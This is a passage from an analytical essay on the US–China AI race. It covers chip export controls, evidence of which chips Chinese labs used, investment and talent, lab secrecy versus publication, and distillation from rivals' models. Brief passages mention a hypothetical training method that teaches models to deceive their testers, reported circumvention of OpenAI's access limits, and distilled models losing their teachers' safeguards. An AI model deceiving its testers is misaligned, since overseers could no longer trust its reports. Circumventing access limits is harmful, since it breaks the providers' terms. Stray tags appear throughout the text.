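Chinese companies could also rent chips abroad. The October 2023 rule banned exports to other countries "for an entity" with headquarters in China, but did not specify whether this covered renting out computing time. Data centres in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced American chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). After BIS retreated from the Diffusion Rule, it was also unclear for almost a year how the rules applied to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. An industry source cited in The Next Web's *US moves to close the loophole* (2026) estimated that hundreds of thousands of advanced chips may have reached Chinese-linked companies abroad in that time.

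BIS released a rule against this practice in mid-November 2026, and it took effect on 19 November. BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from getting around existing restrictions through data centres in third countries. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows its chips are going to a data centre outside the United States that gives Chinese companies access to more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). The same limit applies to companies from Macau, Russia, Iran and 19 other countries.

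TPP is the number of operations a chip can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 does about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of about 15,800. The threshold is therefore

12,000,000 / 15,832 ≈ 758 chips

The H800 has the same rating, so the limit allows 750 of them. V3's final run used 2.788 million chip-hours, which would take about 155 days on that many chips, compared with the 57 days DeepSeek needed. A company could put up with that delay, but larger runs would take too long. Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* estimates that Kimi K3's final run used 2,000 to 3,000 of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips for two to three months. The limit allows 333 Blackwell chips, on which a run of that size would take about a year and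 a half.

Splitting the work between several data centres would not help much, because BIS counts "linked" data centres that share a workload as one, and the chips in a large pretraining run have to exchange results constantly. Unlinked data centres could still run separate experiments. Training that needs fewer chips also fits within the limit. The reinforcement learning that produced R1-Zero and R1 took about 142,000 chip-hours, or eight days on 750 chips.

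The rule has other gaps. According to National Law Review, the rule does not cover data centres inside the United States, because the chips there have not been exported. It also exempts systems used only to recommend products or content, which matters to ByteDance and Alibaba. However, the threshold is less than half of what the Diffusion Rule would have let a single customer buy each year without a licence. BIS also says that a Chinese company using more than half of a data centre's computing power has needed a licence since 2023, whatever the data centre's size.

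The rule may not survive in this form. BIS had earlier advised that a company providing computing capacity was not exporting anything, and had supported a bill, which Congress has not passed, to give it authority over remote access. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) therefore questions whether BIS has the power to impose the whole rule. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence, so the main effects will not show before mid-February 2027. Martin Lau, the president of Tencent, said the rule "sets everyone back in China", according to The Indian Express's *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*.

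### Which chips Chinese laboratories used

Blackwell chips need a US licence for export to China, and nobody has reported one. Unemployment Labs nevertheless found signs of them in six Chinese models released since April 2026, including DeepSeek V4, Kimi K3 and MiniMax-M3. Before training, software fills a model with random-looking numbers, and the exact sequence depends on the chip that generates it. Traces of these numbers survive in the finished weights. The researchers searched about six trillion combinations of starting values and hardware layouts for ones that reproduced the traces. The method correctly identified the hardware for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed it.

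The fingerprint identifies the kind of chip that generated the starting numbers, and the same kind probably did the training. It does not show where the chip was. DeepSeek and Moonshot may have smuggled chips into China or rented them in Malaysia, which many lawyers considered legal at the time. In either case, these companies had better access to good chips than the text of the export controls would suggest.

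But access to Blackwell was not essential. The newest Alibaba and Z.ai models that Unemployment Labs could read showed signs of Nvidia's older Hopper chips, which include the H800, H100 and H200. Z.ai's models were among the best in China in 2026.

### Investment, people and electricity

Stanford HAI's index puts private investment in AI in 2025 at $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, a ratio of 23 to 1. According to the index, this probably understates Chinese spending because the government also finances AI companies through state-backed funds. The figure also omits what established companies spend out of their own income. DeepSeek added nothing to China's 2025 total, but in June 2026 it raised money from outside investors equal to about 60% of that total.

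The planned capital spending of the big internet companies is a better measure for frontier models. For 2026, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together planned to spend up to about ten times the highest amount ByteDance discussed. Much of this money pays for serving customers, so the gap in training compute may be smaller still.

Of the three resources, the United States and China are closest to equal in people. MacroPolo, an American think tank, studied researchers whose papers were accepted by NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2022. Among the top fifth, 47% had taken their first degree in China and 18% in the United States, but 42% worked in the United States and 28% in China. American laboratories depend heavily on Chinese graduates, and China keeps enough of them to staff several strong laboratories. A Hoover Institution study found that more than half of the researchers behind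 DeepSeek's papers had never left China to study or work.

This helps explain why Chinese developers can adopt new methods so fast. A published method is useful only to a team that can make it work on thousands of chips, and that skill is hard to buy. The Swiss institutions behind Apertus used newer chips than DeepSeek did for V3, and more than twice as many chip-hours, but their model was much weaker.

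Electricity is plentiful in China but has mattered less so far, and it will become a real advantage only when China can make enough chips to use it. China generated about 10,000 terawatt-hours in 2024, more than twice as much as the United States. A data centre that draws a gigawatt all year uses about 9 terawatt-hours, less than 0.1% of Chinese output. In the United States, developers can wait years for a grid connection. Cheap power also makes up for less efficient chips. SemiAnalysis estimated in 2025 that Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, a system of 384 Chinese-designed processors, uses about 2.3 times as much electricity per operation as a comparable Nvidia rack. But electricity is a small expense for a single training run. V3's final run used perhaps 3.6 gigawatt-hours, which would cost around $300,000 at eight cents per kilowatt-hour.

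### Whether scarcity made Chinese laboratories more inventive

Many commentators concluded from V3 and R1 that export controls had backfired, reasoning that the chip shortage forced Chinese engineers to invent more efficient methods. This is true only if Chinese laboratories were short of compute, the shortage led them to methods they would not otherwise have looked for, and those methods made up for at least part of the missing compute.

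The best evidence comes from V3's design. It is a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token, so V3 uses only a small share of its parameters at a time. DeepSeek also compressed the data that the model stores about earlier tokens, which reduces the memory needed to run it, and did much of the arithmetic on 8-bit numbers. It wrote its own software to let chips keep calculating while they exchange data. Waiting for data was an especially serious problem on the H800 because of its slow connections, so here the controls clearly influenced what DeepSeek's engineers worked on. Moonshot's and DeepSeek's work on sparse attention also fits the claim, since it reduces the compute needed for long texts.

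But well-funded American laboratories work on the same methods. Google researchers, who had no shortage of chips, developed mixture-of-experts language models years before DeepSeek existed. V3 uses 5.5% of its parameters on each token, and the American models with published figures use a similar share, 5.1% for Meta's Muse Spark Open and about 4% for gpt-oss-120b. A company with ten times the chips has just as much reason to be efficient, because it can use the savings to train a larger model. Chinese laboratories may also look more inventive than they are because they publish their methods, while American ones keep most of theirs secret.

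*LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) applies standard formulas to V3's size and training data and gets about 2.5 million chip-hours, close to the 2.8 million DeepSeek reported. The paper concludes that DeepSeek did not evade the usual scaling laws, so a laboratory that wants a better model still needs more compute.

*Rethinking LLM Advancement* quotes DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, as saying in 2024 that money had never been the problem for his company and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepSeek had postponed its next model after failing to train it on Huawei's chips. In late November 2026 Ahmed wrote in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind because of export controls, immature Chinese chips and a crackdown on distillation. If scarcity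 helped, tighter controls should instead narrow the gap between the two countries.

Scarcity therefore probably influenced which problems Chinese engineers solved, especially communication between chips, but there is little sign that it made them more inventive overall. The places with the least compute, such as universities and most European companies, have not produced frontier models. Chinese laboratories had several thousand good chips and many skilled engineers, which those places lacked.

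### When AI does the research

Chinese laboratories have fewer chips, but so far their good researchers have partly made up for it. That could change if AI systems did the research, because a company could then add researchers by running more copies of a model. A laboratory with four times the chips could run about four times as many automated researchers and give them four times the compute for experiments, so the American advantage in compute would also become an advantage in research.

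AI may already be speeding up AI research. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigated Anthropic from the inside in 2026 and estimated that the company is making progress about twice as fast as it used to, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of the speed-up. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, took this to mean that AI alone is speeding up Anthropic's progress by a factor of 1.7, which is five months ahead of the scenario's schedule (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*). On 10 November the group forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. The term means a system so good that a company would rather replace all its human researchers with it than employ the best humans in the world without any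 AI.

The evidence behind this forecast is hard to check. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz notes that METR found no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration, but that Anthropic removed the analysis of possible bottlenecks from the published report. Much of the evidence also comes from unreleased models. From public models alone, one could argue that the pace was steady apart from a single jump at Claude Mythos. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. The writer Ramez Naam is more sceptical. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he uses OpenAI's and Google's data on how their own staff use AI to argue that it manages much shorter tasks in real work than on benchmarks, and that the difference is growing. His argument uses little or no data from Anthropic, where METR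 found the acceleration.

Release dates offer a rough check on whether the acceleration is widening the gap between the two countries. If American progress had doubled in speed in October 2025, when METR's faster period begins, and Chinese progress had continued at its old pace, the backward-looking lag would have grown by half a month every month. Starting from three or four months, it would have reached eight or nine by December 2026. Raschka's estimate for open-weight models on 3 December was only three months, although the estimate of six to seven months for hacking ability is closer to eight or nine.

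Chinese laboratories have probably sped up too. They can use AI for their own research, including American models where they can get access, and they continue to learn from what American companies release. The gap may be widening mainly among models that companies do not release.

A few months' lead would matter much more if AI did most of the research. Chinese laboratories would get automated researchers once their own models were good enough, but by then the leader would have improved its automated researchers and would have more chips to run them on. Whether the lag then widened would depend largely on how much the leader released. If it sold its best models to the public, competitors could study them, train on their outputs and use them for research. If it kept them for its own research, competitors would have to rediscover more of its methods, with fewer chips.

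## What labs publish and what they keep secret

A leading lab's disclosures affect how much its competitors have to rediscover. A lab can publish part of its work and keep the rest secret, and some parts help competitors far more than others.

| Part | What it gives a rival | Usual practice in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Idea | An approach worth trying | Hard to hide once the model is on sale |
| Method | Steps and settings, which save experiments | Chinese laboratories often publish it, American ones seldom |
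| Code | Working software, which saves engineering time | Both publish some tools and keep most training code |
| Weights | The finished model | Common in China, rare for the best American models |
| Training data | The material for repeating the training | Almost nobody publishes it |
| Failures | Dead ends to avoid | Rare, though DeepSeek described some of its own |

Ideas and methods are the hardest to protect. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study from the American research institute RAND, points out that a company can keep weights on a few guarded servers, but a method also exists in documents, conversations and people's heads. Some of the most valuable methods are also simple. The transformer, the 2017 design behind nearly all language models, could have leaked through an overheard phone call.

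*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies out of 100 on what they disclose. The average was 40, and the companies revealed least about their training data, their compute and how people use their models. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, which all publish model weights, averaged only 30. The index also gives points for disclosing things that hardly help a rival, such as usage policies, so a company can score low even if it publishes very detailed papers on its methods, as DeepSeek does.

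### From GPT-2 to GPT-4

American laboratories used to publish most of their work. Google's researchers described the transformer in an open paper, and OpenAI built its GPT models on that design. In February 2019 OpenAI published its paper on GPT-2 but released only the smallest of four versions, with 124 million parameters. It held back the full model, with 1.5 billion, because it feared that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and spam. It released the larger versions in stages and the full one in November, saying that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. By then two researchers from Brown University had released their own copy, which they said cost about $50,000 in cloud computing.

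When OpenAI introduced GPT-3 in 2020, it still described the model's size, structure and mix of training text, but it kept the weights private and sold access to the model. Laboratories had also begun to delay their papers. By one estimate, OpenAI could have published the GPT-3 paper four months earlier, and DeepMind could have published the paper on its Gopher model nine months earlier.

OpenAI's report on GPT-4, published in March 2023, gave test results and a long account of risks but left out the model's size, hardware, compute, data and training method. OpenAI cited competition and safety as its reasons. Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, told The Verge that the company's earlier openness had been a mistake. Knowing the number of parameters would help a rival plan a training run but would hardly help a criminal, so competition probably explains most of the omissions.

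The Financial Times reported in 2025 that Google DeepMind was waiting six months to publish generative AI papers it considered strategic. Wan and colleagues' transparency index has scored six companies every year since 2023. Of these, Meta and OpenAI were the two most transparent in 2023 and the two least transparent in 2025. The index changed its criteria in 2025, which may explain part of their fall.

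### The Chinese turn to open weights

Chinese laboratories have moved toward releasing open models. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a commission that advises the US Congress, uses Epoch AI's data to count 32 open Chinese models up to 2022 and 337 up to 2025. The American count rose from 213 to 622 over the same period. Since 2023 China has had more open models than closed ones, which has never been true of the United States. The Chinese government claims a far higher total, 1,509 by July 2025, but some counts include every adapted version of an existing model.

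Reputation and recruitment were early motives for publishing models. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that publishing earned his company respect and attracted talent, and that a closed model could protect a lead only for a while. A popular open model also helps a new company find customers and investors, as Luong notes in the cases of Moonshot and MiniMax. Once several companies had released open models, the others had to follow. Baidu's chief executive had argued for closed models, but the company published the weights of its Ernie 4.5 models in June 2025. The Decoder's *China captured the global lead in open-weight AI development during 2025* attributes the change to competition from other open models.

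Chinese companies and the government both support open releases partly because they want Chinese models adopted abroad. According to a Stanford analysis reported by The Decoder, Chinese developers accounted for 17.1% of downloads from the model-sharing site Hugging Face in the year to August 2025, compared with 15.8% for American developers. Thorbecke writes in *Why China can’t quit ‘open’ AI* that giving models away weakens the advantage American companies are trying to gain by spending on data centres.

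The role of export controls is less clear. Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, argue that the controls made open models more valuable in China, because nobody abroad can cut off a model that runs on local machines. They counted how often developers copied public code for language models to work on it. Around major US policy announcements, copying rose by 0.143 copies a week for each Chinese repository, or about one extra copy a week for every seven repositories, and by 0.012 for each American one. But these figures measure what users did, so they are weak evidence of why companies published weights. A popular Chinese release at about the same time could have produced the same rise. Chinese policy had also favoured open-source software since at least 2015, long before the controls. The controls' more direct effect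 is probably a shortage of chips for serving customers, which publishing weights eases.

### Alibaba and Z.ai in 2026

In the spring of 2026 Alibaba and Z.ai began to close some of their models, Alibaba with Qwen3.6-Plus and Qwen3.5-Omni and Z.ai with GLM-5-Turbo. ChinaTalk's *China's AI Companies Are Going Closed Source* attributes this to financial pressure. Investors from the Gulf states, for example, had put about $15 billion into Anthropic and OpenAI but only about $100 million into Z.ai and MiniMax. Alibaba also closed its next flagship, as *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power* reports, but continued to publish smaller models.

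Z.ai and Alibaba published top models again in the summer. Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.2 in June and GLM-5.3 in August. Alibaba released Qwen3.8-Max, with 2.4 trillion parameters, a few weeks after Moonshot announced Kimi K3. According to *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*, it was the first model in Alibaba's largest class with downloadable weights, although the open version handled only text. In November Alibaba kept Qwen4-Max closed and promised smaller open versions, according to The Straits Times' *Alibaba unveils new flagship AI model in riposte to US rivals*.

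In July Chinese officials talked with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting overseas access to the country's best models, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026). Ten days later Xi Jinping called for more open source in a speech that many people read as a promise to keep publishing weights. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, points out that Xi's next point was the need for security and control, and that Chinese law requires both openness and control without giving either priority.

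In October China's Commerce Ministry proposed export controls on the weights and source code of leading models. *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (Straits Times, 2026) reports that the draft covers models that were trained on "important data" and either have at least 2 trillion parameters or rank among the world's top ten. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) lists a further threshold of 10²⁶ training operations. Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max both exceed the parameter threshold. The draft exempts open-source technology that is already public and offers easier licensing for other open-source exports, so the effect on new weights depends on the final rules.

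Ding and Anderson's *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* links the closing of Qwen4-Max to this proposal and reports that Tencent and Moonshot reduced the hacking abilities of their latest models. The proposal cannot explain the closed models of the spring, when Alibaba already needed the income. Alibaba seems to be responding to circumstances more than changing its principles, since it closed its best model when it wanted customers to pay and opened one when Moonshot was getting the attention.

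### Two arguments about publication

The case for secrecy, which American companies and many security officials accept, runs as follows.

1. Better methods are worth a great deal, because they cut the compute needed for a given result by about a factor of three a year.
2. A rival can copy a published method for much less than it cost to discover.
3. Without publication, the rival would not have had the method for a long time.
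4. The publisher gets less in return than it gives away.
5. Publication therefore hands rivals progress that they did not pay for.

The opposing case, which Liang made for DeepSeek, starts from the number of competitors.

1. Several capable groups read the same literature and are pursuing the same results.
2. One of them will therefore find a secret method within months.
3. Secrets also leak, through rumours, products and people who change jobs.
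4. Secrecy has costs, because good researchers want to publish and outsiders cannot improve what they cannot see.
5. Secrecy therefore buys little.

A published method helps only rivals that have the chips and engineers to use it. OpenAI published GPT-3's method in 2020, but Meta did not release open weights for a model of the same size until May 2022. The main obstacle for others was compute, followed by engineering skill. The leading Chinese laboratories now have enough of both to use what others publish. The arguments for and against publishing therefore differ mainly on how long these laboratories would take without that help.

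### What a secret is worth

A developer that publishes a method still has the method. It loses only its advantage over rivals, so secrecy is worth that advantage multiplied by the time it would have lasted. The advantage ends when a rival rediscovers the method, when someone leaks it or when a better method replaces it. If each of these is equally likely in any month, and on its own would take an average of *R*, *K* and *B* months, the average life of the secret is

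*L* = 1 / (1/*R* + 1/*K* + 1/*B*)

Suppose the method is worth $20 million a month, a leak would take two years on average and a better method one year.

| Average time to rediscovery, *R* | Average life of the secret | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 1.6 months | $32 million |
| 6 months | 3.4 months | $69 million |
| 12 months | 4.8 months | $96 million |
| 24 months | 6.0 months | $120 million |
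| Never | 8.0 months | $160 million |

If publishing a method would bring in $50 million through recruits, customers and other people's improvements, the company should publish if it expects a rival to rediscover the method within about three and a half months. Because methods go out of date, even one that nobody would ever rediscover is worth only five times as much as one that a rival would find in two months.

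The same reasoning gives a rough effect on the lag between countries. A follower that gets every new method six months late needs about 3^(6/12) = 1.73 times as much compute for the same result. At the growth rate in the last section, a 12-fold rise in effective compute a year, this adds

12 × ln 1.73 / ln 12 ≈ 2.6 months

to the lag. That is an upper figure for six months of secrecy, since companies do not manage to hide every method.

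### How long secrets have lasted

There are few documented cases of how long labs have kept advances secret. In *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, a post from the safety group Redwood Research, Buck estimates that OpenAI kept o1 secret for ten months, from November 2023 at the latest until September 2024. OpenAI had finished GPT-4's pretraining about seven months before releasing the model. It ended both secrets itself by releasing a product, so rediscovery without any hint might have taken longer. DeepSeek showed a reasoning model only ten weeks after the announcement of o1-preview, so the parts of the method that were still secret protected OpenAI for a few more months.

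In 2022, DeepMind published the "Chinchilla" scaling laws, which showed that developers should increase a model's size and its training text together, and that most large models had been trained on far too little text. According to Buck, people at OpenAI and Anthropic already knew this, so before publication each of the three companies could have believed that it alone knew. Buck has also heard that OpenAI made the opposite mistake, assuming that its competitors knew about reinforcement learning on chains of thought when they did not.

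Buck guesses that, overall, working inside a frontier company is worth about as much as seeing two and a half months into the future. This is a personal judgment about information that helps with safety, so an engineer at a rival company might value the same access quite differently.

A larger study, *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026), estimates how much private methods matter. It splits the differences between 809 models' scores on a difficult knowledge test into parts due to compute, progress shared by the whole field, the developer and the individual model. Among the best models, compute explained 80–90% of performance. Among smaller models, methods mattered much more. The compute needed to reach one fixed, modest score fell 50-fold among the major developers, and private and shared methods contributed about equally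 to the drop.

These results fit the second argument for companies at the frontier and the first for those just behind it. A secret method alone will not keep a company ahead, but a follower with few chips gains a lot from learning how to reach an existing level with less compute. The study probably overstates the role of compute. It covers models from 2022 to early 2025, which includes little of the period of reasoning models, and it estimates compute only from parameters and training text, which leaves out reinforcement learning. It also treats Llama 2 as the best model of its first period, although GPT-4 was already out and stronger.

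On this evidence, a valuable secret lasts from a few months to about a year. That matters because the whole American lead is only months, but a lead built on secrets would not last without more compute.

### Who reads and cites whom

Published research helps a rival only if the rival reads it. *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research* (Gallo, Di Clemente and Lengyel, 2026) examines nearly two million AI papers from 1990 to 2021. Simple counts of joint papers and citations would mislead, because large countries have more of both. In 2021, for example, France wrote 198 papers with Italy and 52 with Tunisia, but those were 5% of Italy's international papers and 15% of Tunisia's. The study therefore compares the real counts with those in random networks where each country keeps roughly its real total of links.

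The United States and China wrote fewer papers together, and cited each other less, than expected from the random networks. This shortfall grew from 2000 to 2021, even though the numbers of joint papers and citations rose. Distance and language could explain a shortfall between the two largest producers, but they don't explain its growth as easily. The shortfall began growing long before the export controls, and the data end before ChatGPT's release. The data also cover mainly ordinary academic papers, and an engineer can use a paper without citing it.

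Studies of which models researchers use show much more contact between the two countries. Jin and colleagues found that American and Chinese researchers mention Chinese open models in their papers at about the same rate. Companies in both countries also refer to each other's models and modestly favor their own country's. But American patents hardly mention Chinese models, probably because lawyers review them and companies do not want to advertise the connection. According to Thorbecke, the coding company Cursor confirmed only after long speculation that it had partly built its Composer 2 model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5.

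Luong cites an investor's estimate that 80% of American start-ups build on Chinese models. But Thorbecke reports what seems to be the same estimate as 80% of the companies that pitch to the investor's firm and use open-source AI, a much smaller group.

### Multiples, duplicated work and credit

Secrecy makes independent discovery more common, because competitors who don't know about a result keep searching and some find it themselves, as happened with the Chinchilla scaling laws.

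Duplicate searches are expensive. Suppose again that five groups would each need two years on average, so the first succeeds after about five months, and that each spends $10 million a month looking. If the first publishes at once and the others stop, the search costs about $240 million. If each keeps its result secret and the others continue until they succeed, they spend $1.2 billion discovering the same method five times. Real costs fall in between, because competitors learn from a new product that the method exists, which shortens their search.

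Secrecy also makes credit harder to settle, because a group that published nothing has to prove what it knew and when, as in the Navier–Stokes dispute. Fear of losing credit can in turn lead to more secrecy. Tao warned that the mere rumour of someone working on a problem can now set off a huge AI effort to solve it first (comment reproduced in Willison, 2026). He thinks mathematicians may stop sharing promising research directions, which would reverse centuries of open science.

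### Safety findings

Labs have the least reason to keep safety research secret. If one lab finds that a training method teaches models to deceive their testers, it benefits when its rivals know this too, because an accident with a rival's model could harm everyone. The lab gives up little competitive advantage by telling them, since the finding does not make their models more capable.

Some safety research does make models more capable, however. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a method for training models on people's judgments of which answer is better. They wanted systems to do what people intend, and the method later helped turn raw language models into useful chatbots. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use it as an example of a secret that would have improved all of a rival's later models if the rival had obtained it early. Detailed findings about dangerous abilities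 are difficult to publish for a different reason, because a description of how a model broke into a system can also show attackers how to do the same. A developer can share such a finding with the people at risk without publishing it. According to Ding and Anderson, Z.ai did this when it warned organisations about weaknesses in their software before releasing GLM-5.3's weights.

AI companies keep some important safety information to themselves. Buck thinks safety training is the most important subject on which insiders know much more than outsiders. Insiders know, for example, how companies shape a model's character and what problems they run into. Wan and colleagues found that developers often publish the results of risk tests but not enough detail for others to repeat the tests. Buck expects the leading company to become more secretive if AI speeds up its research, because a company that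 is comfortably ahead has less need to release its models. Outsiders would then have little information about safety when they need it most.

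## Distillation, or training on a rival's outputs

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. A rival can do this even when a company keeps its methods and weights secret, because the company still sells its model's answers. American companies and officials say Chinese laboratories owe much of their progress to distillation, while China's government calls it normal practice.

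### Matching a teacher's probabilities

In 2006 three researchers at Cornell University trained one small model on the predictions of a large collection of models, and it did almost as well as the collection. Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean at Google developed the idea and in 2015 named it distillation. They wanted cheaper models for products, so the large model and the small one belonged to the same company. Frontier laboratories still routinely distill their own models, as Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) acknowledges.

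Pretraining compares a model's probabilities with the one word that actually came next. Distillation compares them with the teacher's whole list of probabilities. If the teacher gives word *i* the probability *p*ᵢ and the student gives it *q*ᵢ, the student's error is

*L* = −Σᵢ *p*ᵢ log *q*ᵢ

Suppose there are only three words to choose from, and the text so far is "She poured the milk into the".

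| Word | Teacher, *p* | Student, *q* | −*p* log *q* |
|---|---|---|---|
| cup | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| bowl | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.56 |
| shoe | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.05 |

The errors add up to 1.16. A student that matched the teacher exactly would have an error of 0.82, the lowest possible.

The model computes its probabilities from a score for each word, and *L* changes with the score of word *i* at the rate *q*ᵢ − *p*ᵢ. That rate is −0.20 for "cup", −0.15 for "bowl" and +0.35 for "shoe", so training raises the first two scores and lowers the third. If the student had instead trained on a web page where the sentence ended in "cup", the rates would have been −0.60, +0.20 and +0.40, and training would have lowered the score of "bowl" even though that word also fits the sentence. A student needs fewer examples from a teacher because the teacher's list contains information about the words it did not choose.

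Hinton and his colleagues strengthened this effect by dividing all the scores by a number *T*, the temperature, before turning them into probabilities. At *T* = 2 the teacher's probabilities become 0.49, 0.37 and 0.14, so the less likely words count for more.

### Training on text alone

Companies sell their models' text, not the full lists of probabilities, so a rival that asks the teacher to finish the sentence sees one word. The student's error is 0.92 if that word is "cup" or "shoe" and 1.61 if it is "bowl". Over many answers the teacher writes "cup" 60% of the time, "bowl" 35% and "shoe" 5%, and the average error is

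0.60 × 0.92 + 0.35 × 1.61 + 0.05 × 0.92 = 1.16

This is the same as before. Text alone therefore teaches the student the same probabilities, but it takes many more examples.

Developers ask the teacher a large set of questions, save the answers and fine-tune the student on them. Long answers are more useful than short ones because the student trains on every token. The answer to an AIME problem is a single number, but the reasoning that leads to it may run to 10,000 tokens.

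In a newer form of distillation, the student answers first and the teacher corrects it, so training concentrates on the student's own mistakes. Alibaba tested this in 2025, using its own Qwen3 models as teacher and student. The student solved 55.0% of the 2024 AIME after training on the teacher's finished answers, and 74.4% after the teacher had also corrected its attempts, using about a tenth of the compute that reinforcement learning took. Alibaba had access to its teacher's probabilities. A company distilling a rival's model usually doesn't, but it can ask that model to grade the student's answers. Anthropic alleges that DeepSeek had Claude score answers for use in reinforcement learning.

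### What transfers and what does not

Distillation works best for skills that show in the text, such as working through a problem, writing code or using software tools. In DeepSeek's experiments, a 7-billion-parameter mathematical model from Alibaba scored 22.3% on the 2024 AIME after reinforcement learning alone. Its successor, which is the same size, scored 55.5% after DeepSeek trained it on about 800,000 examples prepared with R1, though part of the difference may come from the newer starting model. DeepSeek used this kind of distillation to make the smaller models it published with *DeepSeek-R1*.

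Distillation can work with few examples if the student model is already strong. In early 2025 a team led from Stanford fine-tuned an Alibaba model with 32 billion parameters on 1,000 problems with reasoning from one of Google's Gemini models, which took 26 minutes on 16 chips. The resulting model, s1, scored 57% on the AIME mathematics exam, compared with 45% for o1-preview, but on graduate-level science questions it scored 60% to o1-preview's 73%. The Alibaba model had already learned the mathematics in pretraining, so the examples only had to get it to reason at length and check its work, but they could not teach it chemistry that was missing from its pretraining.

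Researchers at Berkeley had found the same limit in 2023, when they trained open models on ChatGPT's answers. People rated the imitations about as highly as ChatGPT, but the training barely improved the models' scores on tests of knowledge and reasoning, except on tasks like those in the training examples.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) makes a stronger claim, that gains in general reasoning carry over to subjects the examples hardly cover, including biology and hacking. It adds that Anthropic's safeguards do not carry over. The claim about reasoning needs outside confirmation, because Anthropic cites its own research without giving figures and wants governments to act against distillation. The claim about safeguards is easier to accept, since a company collecting answers about programming will see few refusals.

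Distillation also does not give the student's developer the method that produced the teacher. To go beyond the teacher, the developer needs its own reinforcement learning, several teachers with different strengths, or a newer teacher.

### Between parallel development and copying

Training on a rival's outputs is a separate level on the scale of dependence, but few models fit entirely within it. A laboratory may design a model, pretrain it on its own chips for months and then fine-tune it partly on a rival's answers. The design and pretraining are parallel development, the fine-tuning is partly copying, and outsiders cannot tell how much of the model's ability comes from each.

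Using a rival's model to help develop one's own is even harder to classify. Anthropic alleges that Alibaba used Claude to develop its training software, as American engineers also do every day. This would break Anthropic's rules, because the company does not sell Claude to Chinese-owned companies, but a model built with that software would not necessarily have been trained on Claude's outputs.

Developers sometimes train on rivals' outputs by accident. People have posted chatbot answers all over the web since 2022, so every developer that trains on recent web pages trains on them too, as DeepSeek did with V3-Base. This can lead a model to give the wrong name. In December 2023, users reported that Google's Gemini Pro called itself Baidu's Ernie when they asked in Chinese, though nobody took this as proof that Google had copied Baidu.

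The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3* reports that Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the safety group Redwood Research, analysed Kimi K3's answers statistically and found that the model called itself Claude in a significant share of them. This makes it likely that K3 trained on a good deal of Claude's text, but it does not show whether Moonshot collected that text on purpose or which version of Claude wrote it.

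### OpenAI and DeepSeek

In January 2025, soon after R1 came out, OpenAI said that DeepSeek might have used its data without permission to train a rival model, but it published no evidence. DeepSeek answered in September, when *Nature* published DeepSeek's paper on R1. According to Scientific American, DeepSeek's researchers told the paper's reviewers that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples written by OpenAI's models. Huan Sun of Ohio State University called this reply "as convincing as what we could see in any publication".

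Two facts support DeepSeek's reply. OpenAI hid o1's full reasoning from users, and V3-Base's training data ends in July 2024, two months before o1-preview came out. But the reply covers only reasoning examples, not other answers from OpenAI's models, and DeepSeek has not published its training data.

OpenAI repeated the accusation in February 2026, this time to a committee of the House of Representatives. According to Just Security, OpenAI said DeepSeek employees had developed ways around OpenAI's access limits and systematically collected its models' outputs. That could be true even if DeepSeek's account of R1 is accurate, because DeepSeek released several more models in 2025.

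### Anthropic's counts

Anthropic has published the most detailed allegations. It began on 23 February 2026 by accusing DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts between them. In a letter of 10 June to two senators, it accused Alibaba of using almost 25,000 more. Its September report added Z.ai, Xiaomi and SenseTime. The table gives the number of exchanges (a request and Claude's answer) that Anthropic attributed to each company. The two Alibaba figures cover overlapping periods, so they should not be added together.

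| Company | Period | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Reported in February 2026 | over 150,000 |
| Moonshot | Reported in February 2026 | over 3.4 million |
| MiniMax | Reported in February 2026 | over 13 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 |
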